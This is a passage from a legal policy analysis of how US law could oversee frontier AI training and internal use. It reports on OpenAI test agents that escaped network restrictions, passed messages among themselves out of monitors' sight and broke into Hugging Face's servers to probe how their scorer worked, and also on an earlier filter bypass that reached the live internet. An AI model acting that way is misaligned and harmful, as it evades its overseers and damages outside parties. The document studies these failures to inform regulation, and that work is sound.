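The public's loss is 26 times as large, but the company would write its disclosures for shareholders. It could also protect itself with a general statement that models may behave in unexpected ways, from which an official would learn very little. The SEC's concern is whether investors had accurate information, so it could punish a false statement about security but not order the company to improve its security.

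Employees may be a better source of information. Under an SEC rule, no company, public or private, may stop people from reporting possible securities violations. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged such reports. The rule covers a report about a safety problem only if the company may also have misled investors about that problem.

### OpenAI's September pause

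On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model was training on a web search task in which it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filter on the system that looks up internet addresses, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools.

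OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough. The argument depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. The company said publicly that the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls.

OpenAI made the decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. If OpenAI followed this procedure in September, nobody outside the company had a vote. OpenAI also set the condition for restarting, which was that it be "confident" in its additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

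OpenAI announced the wider pause within hours of another disclosure, on September 25, about agents that had acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. It had warned the affected agencies about those earlier incidents, but there is no public account of it notifying a federal regulator of the September 20 incident before the announcement. OpenAI did meet the deadline it had set for itself four days before that incident, when it promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, with longer for complex ones. Chen told Axios that the company was disclosing incidents voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard.

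During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on October 1. The company announced this on October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that staff could also use the models again. The most capable models were therefore back in training for about three weeks before the public knew that the company considered them safe enough.

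Federal law does not appear to have required any of this. The SEC's four-day rule covered only listed companies. CISA had no final rule on reporting incidents, and its proposed rule would have required reports only of incidents that caused serious harm. The June executive order made testing voluntary and covered models headed for release. According to Condon, President Trump did not want to force a pause either, and told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

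Most of the outside rules that OpenAI acknowledges do not come from federal agencies. When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it singled out two emerging legal requirements, California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The framework also has a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally.

The pause is good evidence that a developer can stop expensive work when it finds a problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt to some training earlier that summer and says the company's largest planned run remained on hold. But a rival that found the same gap could have patched it, said nothing and carried on without breaking any federal law on training.

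Company rules are also easy to change. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never plans to release it. In August, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra system might have reached that level for cybersecurity and that the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, but no agency had to approve it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says safety documentation "should be required" before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but does not specify who should require it.

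### Outside evaluators

Some developers now let outsiders examine their internal work. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

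Anthropic went further in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

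METR's evaluators at Anthropic are like bank examiners in where they work and what they see, but their legal position is quite different. A bank cannot choose its federal examiner or end the examination, and its regulators can order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If METR's staff concluded that a training run was dangerous, they could argue with management and eventually publish a report, but the run could continue in the meantime.

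Even so, these evaluators may be the best source an agency has. The FTC planned to seek information from METR in its investigation of AI companies, and someone who has watched a model for months can tell investigators which records to ask for. But developers may become less willing to work with evaluators if every evaluator is a potential witness.

### Objections to regulating this stage

Developers have good reason to fear for their trade secrets. A report on training methods would be valuable to any rival or foreign government, and an agency that collected such reports from every leading company would be an obvious target for hackers. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can already go to prison, but that doesn't protect the reports from hackers. Collecting less information would protect trade secrets better. An agency could learn that a model had escaped its network restrictions, and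 for how long, without receiving the weights or the training method. It could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, as bank examiners do.

The objection about research freedom is harder to answer, because researchers sometimes have to make a model more dangerous to study it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in the Hugging Face incident had reduced safeguards so that staff could fully test their hacking ability. A rule requiring normal refusals at all times would have prevented the test. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, drew the opposite lesson, that models are running without guardrails inside AI companies. Both points support a containment rule, under which staff could turn off a model's refusals if they had first shown that it could not reach the outside world. OpenAI itself wants governments to require developers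 to secure the systems they control.

Internal research can also protect the public. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software, that could have let an attacker run code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had removed the cause from the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. A duty to report serious flaws would not have delayed that discovery, as requiring an official's permission for every experiment could have. The duty would also apply to a company that preferred to keep such flaws secret.

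Defining "use" is also a problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that an unclear line between exempt research and regulated deployment could let a company run a model in its daily operations and call it research. Suppose a scientist asks a new model to fix the code for one experiment, and a week later the same model starts maintaining the software that trains its successor. The first task looks like research and the second like operations, although nobody has moved or changed the model.

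Defining deployment is difficult but manageable. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined could cover more than a public or commercial release, and that some expressly included internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. A statute could borrow that division or use a more practical test, such as whether the model can change systems that the company relies on. It could also follow Ball and Ramakrishnan in putting the duty on the company as a whole, which would make the exact moment of deployment less important.

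### Could Congress regulate a model that nobody sells?

The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and a model that never leaves its developer's computers may not look like commerce. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, planted 23 acres of wheat when his federal quota allowed about 11, and said the extra was for his own farm. The Court upheld his penalty because many farmers doing the same would affect the national price. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it used the same reasoning to let Congress ban marijuana patients grew at home for their own use.

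A frontier developer is an easier case than either. It buys chips and electricity in national markets, hires engineers from across the country, and uses the model to build products for sale. Congress therefore almost certainly has the power to regulate training and internal use, but it has not passed a general law to do so.

Other parts of the Constitution would affect how Congress wrote the law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's secret data as property and held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret. Keeping companies' reports confidential would avoid most of this problem. A ban on certain experiments might face a First Amendment challenge, and courts have not settled how far the right to publish research also protects carrying it out.

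In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment required OSHA to get a warrant before inspecting the working area of a plumbing and electrical company whose owner had refused entry. But the Court allowed OSHA to obtain the warrant under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a particular violation. Congress could give an AI inspector the same procedure.

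## Who is responsible when a model escapes its developer's control?

The lack of outside oversight of internal testing became a practical problem in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI did not realize for days that its agents were responsible. Prosecutors would have trouble naming a person who committed a crime. California did find grounds to sue, but only four months later.

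### The break-in

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so it can decide what safeguards they need. On July 8 it began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access.

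Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They found a way to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The scorer did not check how the strings were obtained, so the attack did not improve the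 agents' scores. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but neither account suggests that they set out to harm Hugging Face or make money.

The attack lasted about two and a half days. Agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and reached five customer datasets, according to OpenAI and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

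METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they said the tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. But OpenAI's account agrees with METR's on the main events.

OpenAI had warnings. Agents first reached the internet on May 26, during training, and an internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access later that month. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, 54 days after the first internet access, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. State attorneys general emphasize in their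 *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face had by then detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI.

### Who would the offender be?

According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the agents' actions would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, if a person had taken them. But the law does not treat software as a person, so nobody can prosecute the agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against its goal. That reasoning is only evidence of how the software behaved, though it would be close to a confession if a human hacker had written it.

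The next candidates are the employees who ran the test. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, sees a plausible case against them under a part of the act that covers recklessness. It argues that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could amount to disregarding a known risk.

However, the recklessness standard in that provision applies only to the damage. The offender must still have "intentionally" entered a computer without authorization, and OpenAI's staff intended the agents to stay inside the test. The lawyers' best-known precedent doesn't resolve this difficulty, because the defendant intended the entry. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had crashed computers across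 the country. He had meant the program to enter those computers, though he had not meant to crash them.

Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they could prove that whoever restarted the tests in July was practically certain that agents would break into strangers' computers. According to OpenAI, one team had seen the warning signs and another handled the July response. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew to convict a bank of failing to report large cash transactions. It is harder to show that a company intended to break into a computer by combining the partial knowledge of several people, none of whom intended it.

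Executive Order 14409 directed the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but a president cannot waive the requirement to prove intent. Courts have given little guidance. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that on August 5 an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed under the act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling does little to clarify how the act applies to agents that act without human direction.

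As Just Security explains, the intent requirement exists because criminal penalties are so severe that the law generally reserves them for deliberate conduct, not accidents. Congress has made exceptions. Under the Clean Water Act, prosecutors had to prove only negligence to send a railroad supervisor in Alaska to prison after a backhoe operator on his project ruptured an oil pipeline beside a river. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no equivalent for a company that carelessly lets its AI agents into someone else's computers.

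### Negligence

A civil negligence claim doesn't require intent. A victim would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused its losses. The sightings in May, the outage in July and the disclosures that followed from other companies would help the victim's case. Anthropic reported that its models had entered three organizations' systems, and Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Each disclosure makes it harder for developers to argue that a later escape was unforeseeable.

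A developer could still argue that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time, or that someone else was at fault. Meta blamed Irregular, an outside company that ran its test, for giving the model internet access by mistake. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI, but it allows these other arguments.

Many of the people affected could recover little. Courts usually limit negligence claims by people who suffered only financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by local businesses that had lost income during a months-long gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. If an attack by AI agents shut down a cloud company, thousands of shops that relied on it could face the same objection.

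Negligence law also depends on someone bringing a case. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters he saw no malicious intent. He later said he had no plans to sue. Hugging Face may care more about good relations with a leading AI developer than about recovering its losses from one break-in. Other victims may not know they have a claim. Two of the three organizations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic reviewed its own records.

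A public interest law group sued OpenAI in California state court over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Such groups can have trouble showing that they lost anything themselves, which a state attorney general usually doesn't have to show.

### What federal officials did

The clearest inquiry by a federal agency is the FTC's consumer protection investigation, which had led to subpoenas but apparently no complaint by early December. Hugging Face's report also gave the FBI a reason to investigate. No charges appear to have followed, though the Justice Department seldom confirms whether a criminal investigation is open.

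CISA and CAISI have more technical knowledge, but neither could make OpenAI report the incident or hand over its models. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios received a briefing and monitored the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

After an airline crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate without the airline's permission, demand records, and publish its findings. By contrast, METR's researchers were at OpenAI by invitation, and the company set the dates they could examine. The closest equivalent to the safety board for hacking was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts within Homeland Security, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

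Members of Congress wrote a series of letters:

- Rep. Greg Casar (2026) and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in August. Casar called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs they had requested.
- Two members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked for a briefing on how the models got around their safeguards and why nobody noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez request briefing from OpenAI following serious AI security incident*.
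- Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry in September and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", Curi reported. Hawley sent 16 questions, due on October 1, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate list, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

A company does not have to answer a letter from a member of Congress, but a committee subpoena is much harder to ignore. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the advocacy group Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked for a full congressional investigation and blamed the lack of binding federal standards. Lawmakers also proposed bills, including a Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt a model, according to Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*.

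Curi reports that the administration's framework for frontier models had no process for public incident reporting in the version officials showed companies in early August, weeks after the break-in. Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, so the companies had to rely largely on memory.

### California's suit

States moved faster. Alabama announced an investigation on August 24, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California announced its own in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

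California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on two general laws, one dating from 1872. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Neither law requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

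| | Unfair competition | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| What California must show | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Interference with a right that a community or many people share |
| Its main argument | OpenAI promised secure, monitored testing and did not provide it | Unsafe tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet |
| Remedies it wants | An order to stop, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | An order to remove the danger |

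OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state appeared to be singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. If other labs had the same problem, OpenAI could more easily argue that its precautions met the industry's standard. But this would be a weak defense against the charge of misleading the public, which depends on what OpenAI itself had promised.

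The misleading-statements claim is probably the state's best, because it resembles an ordinary broken-promise case and California can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its internal records. The nuisance claim is more ambitious. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous, even though the paint was on private walls. But that paint was still there to remove, whereas OpenAI can say it has already tightened its testing. OpenAI can also say that a break-in at one private company did not interfere with a right belonging to the whole public.

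The penalties may be small. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 escapes, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could instead count misleading statements, which might be far more numerous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, under the same law and a related false advertising law. But an order about how OpenAI may test models would probably matter more to the company than either sum.

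According to Bonta, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set of incidents and of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. Even a state with subpoena power can spend months trying to establish what happened.

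### No agency for misalignment

Most federal safety agencies regulate an industry, such as aviation or nuclear power. The attack on Hugging Face came from a software test that had no customers, and it breached a company that no safety agency supervises. Law enforcement can work across industries, but it looks for a culprit, and a misaligned model can do serious damage that no person intended.

An agency would also need to know what counts as adequate control. Nuclear regulators can require that operators be able to shut a reactor down and keep it cool, and inspectors can check both. Frontier models have no agreed equivalent. It is also unclear how to count failures. An agent that posts a file against instructions and a group of 700 agents that attacks a company might each be recorded as one loss of control. If a rival reported five incidents compared with OpenAI's 80, nobody could tell whether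 the rival's models were safer or the rival was looking less carefully.

This would make a court order hard to write. An order to keep agents under reasonable control could be challenged as too vague, as the FTC's order against LabMD was. An order requiring specific measures, such as cutting test systems off from the internet, might be out of date within a year.

No agency is clearly responsible for planning for a loss of control, either. Congress came closest to assigning that job in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, part of its annual defence policy law. The act required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and to add a strategy for such disasters to federal response plans. The think tank RAND prepared an assessment, published in October 2024,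 that covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

AI is therefore on the list, but the strategy Congress asked for mainly concerns helping people after a disaster. FEMA would have a role if a model's attack left a region without power. The act does not make anyone responsible for helping a developer regain control of the model or for deciding when to disconnect a data center. It also gives FEMA no authority over AI companies. Hawley's subcommittee oversees disaster management, so it could usefully question FEMA as well as OpenAI.

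Other plans cover parts of the problem. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to the government's playbooks for cybersecurity incidents, which would help an agency respond if AI agents broke into its network. The president's Super Intelligence Force could recommend a lead agency when it reports in early 2027.

### Is liability after the event enough?

For harms like the Hugging Face break-in, the argument for relying on general law is fairly good. Developers know their own systems better than an inspector would, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to use that knowledge. The standard of care rises with each incident, without a vote in Congress. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and tightened its test environments before any court told it to. The damage was limited, and money could compensate for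 most of it.

These advantages shrink as the possible harm grows. In the earlier hypothetical, a model causes a pandemic that kills a million people. At $13 million a death, the loss would be $13 trillion. A developer worth $500 billion could pay less than 4% of that before it went bankrupt, so even a perfectly functioning court could not make it bear the full cost of the risk. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. It required reactor operators to carry insurance, but also to get a licence first.

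The delay before a lawsuit is an equally serious problem. Cohen and colleagues report that the agents took about 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in under two days. California sued 128 days after the attack began. A lawsuit can change how OpenAI runs its next test, but it could not have interrupted this one, and it would have come too late to help the victims if the agents had done something irreversible.

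The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, so that developers pay for the risk they took and not just the harm that resulted. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of case he has in mind. But California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, not for carelessness alone, so its legislature or courts would have to change the rule.

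The proposal also depends on near misses happening first and on somebody noticing them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, the next case to reach a court could be about a catastrophe.

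## Which harms remain uncovered, and what would new laws add?

Federal law deals best with harms that have an identifiable culprit and a victim who can complain. The table assesses five harms by coverage, trigger, timing and remedy, and is limited to what federal officials could require of a developer. "Covered" means that a suitable power clearly exists, "arguable" means that its existence depends on facts or legal readings a developer could dispute, and "absent" means that no such power is apparent.

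| Harm | Coverage | Trigger | Timing (before the harm) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | Covered: weapons bans apply to everyone | Arguable: the developer must usually know it is helping | Arguable: an injunction against "preparation" | Covered: a court can forbid a release |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Covered: the FTC reaches most companies | Arguable: injury must be "likely" | Arguable: an export letter, if answering a prompt is an export | Arguable: an export letter binds only foreign use |
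| Theft of weights | Arguable: CISA's reporting rule is unfinished | Arguable: the theft must do serious harm | Absent: no agency sets security standards for developers | Arguable: an FTC order, if the company misled customers |
| Loss of control during internal use | Arguable: the FTC, if consumers are hurt | Arguable: an injury outside the company | Absent: no agency supervises the tests | Arguable: an FTC order on future tests |
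| Published dangerous weights | Arguable: export law exempts most published software | Arguable: the upload may be an export | Arguable: only before the upload | Absent: nobody can withdraw the copies |

A row of "arguable" cells is weaker than it looks, because the government has to win on every disputed reading of the law. If a case depended on three such readings, and each independently had a 50% chance in court, the government would win one time in eight. The three harms with an "absent" cell all begin on the developer's own computers, before any customer is involved.

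### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most complete attempt to fill these gaps. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft also dealt with AI's effects on workers and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill.

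The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, evade control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It uses "material" where the FTC Act uses "likely", so Commerce would have a better argument that a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic counts.

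The duties increase with the size of the company:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model by the day of release and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must register with Commerce, publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and normally send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.
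- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier.

The revenue tests create a loophole for internal use, the stage that current law covers worst. A company that spent $10 billion on a model for its own research and sold nothing would not count as large. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a framework, an audit or a verifier.

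The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or use internally, and how it protects the model's weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements within 180 days, but the company would still choose its own risk thresholds. Breaking the framework would itself violate the law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The company would also have to publish its reasons for any major change within 30 days, so it could no longer drop a promise quietly.

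A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Reportable incidents include loss of control and any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if the intruder copies nothing. One team at OpenAI noticed in late May that some of its agents had internet access, several weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If that access counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it to Commerce by early June. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that a few agents on the internet did not qualify.

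### Licensed verifiers and the benefit test

A very large developer would choose its verifier from organizations that Commerce had licensed. The verifier would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to Commerce and the company at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. This would give outsiders like METR's staff at Anthropic a legal right to the access they now have by invitation.

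The verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and magnitude. This avoids the argument over "likely", but it is a weak standard for a popular product. In the earlier example, the model causes 100 expected deaths a year, which at $13 million each is a loss of $1.3 billion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 million people each get $5 more value from the model every year than they pay for it:

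300 million × $5 = $1.5 billion

A model can pass verification even if spending another $200 million on safeguards would prevent 50 deaths. The FTC could catch that omission by applying its unfairness test to the missing safeguards. Congress could fix the verification process by requiring verifiers to ask whether further safeguards would be worth their cost.

The bill also doesn't expressly require a company to follow its verifier's advice. The company must describe its plans, the verifier must give an opinion on them, and Commerce receives both. A company that openly rejected the advice might face no penalty unless Commerce required the correction by regulation or issued an emergency order.

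### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would not have to show that the developer knew of a terrorist's plans, that a foreigner was involved, or that anyone had bought the model. No current civilian power combines those features.

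The secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. If there isn't time, the order can take effect before the developer has that chance. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must then issue a final order with written findings. That order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings based on the facts at the time.

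A developer could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. It could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Commerce's restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could again end before a judge reviewed the evidence. The developer would at least receive the government's evidence if it asked for a hearing, and congressional committees would get a copy of the order within three days.

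The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a material risk that exists today is enough, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. Congress should settle the word's meaning in the text, since it determines whether Commerce can stop a training run because of a bad test result or must wait for signs of an attack.

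For open-weight models, an order would be useful only before the developer publishes the weights, because it would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them evade it, but not strangers who already had copies.

### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any such restriction imposed outside Section 8. The clause would apply whenever this risk was a substantial part of the official's reason, so it would affect several powers that agencies might use now.

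| Existing power | Would the clause block it? |
|---|---|
| FTC injunction against an unsafe release | Probably, if the FTC relied on the risk of mass death; not if it relied on a false claim |
| Injunction under the weapons bans | Probably, if the government's main concern was an imminent attack |
| Injunction to protect nuclear secrets | Unclear, because the stated ground would be disclosure of the secrets |
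| Export letter or emergency economic powers | Depends on the reason, such as catastrophe or foreign espionage |
| Informal request to delay a release | Arguably, since the clause covers any "action" with the effect of restricting a model |
| Demand for reports or test results | Probably not, because it does not restrict the model |

A good argument for the clause is that the hearing, deadlines and written findings would protect nobody if Commerce could bypass them by sending an export letter. The clause might also discourage requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, because an official who asked a company to wait would risk a lawsuit.

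But it would have the perverse effect of preserving agencies' existing powers over lesser dangers while removing some of their powers over the worst ones. The FTC could go to court under ordinary consumer law if a model seemed likely to cause $100 million in damage, but might have to leave the matter to Commerce if the figure were $5 billion and the danger imminent. Officials would also have a reason to describe their concerns narrowly. Commerce could base its next export letter on foreign intelligence and avoid mentioning catastrophe, and a judge would then have to decide what the real reason was.

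Having a single gatekeeper also means that one official could block action. If the commerce secretary refused to act on a credible warning, perhaps because the company was a political ally, the attorney general might be unable to use the weapons laws instead. A better clause would stop other agencies from bypassing section 8's procedures but still let the attorney general ask a judge for an injunction, since a court hearing gives the developer at least as much protection as a hearing at Commerce.

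The clause applies only to federal officials, and the bill preserves state laws that don't target AI developers, so California could continue its suit against OpenAI. In an emergency, a state attorney general might be able to ask a court for an order that a federal agency could not seek.

### Three other bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let Homeland Security order them to do so. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million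 a year from it.

Under the bill, Homeland Security could give an order only after an incident occurs. Incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer did not intend. A test showing that a model could design a pathogen would not count, so the bill would add little protection before a weapon is used.

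*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in and to the Fable 5 episode, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill fits neither case well. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in happened during a test. The government could reply that the definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But "other structured testing" is undefined, and an unreleased model might not count as something the company offers to others. In the Fable 5 episode, Amazon's researchers had found a weakness, but nobody had reported an attack.

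Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would instead make testing compulsory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department set up a testing program within 90 days for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. This would close the biggest gap in CAISI's testing, which companies can decline if they expect a bad result. However, the bill only requires developers to take part, and does not appear to make release depend on passing. According to Congress Docket, it also defines an "adverse AI incident" to include significant erosion of civil liberties or markets. Assessing those harms would take weapons scientists well outside their expertise.

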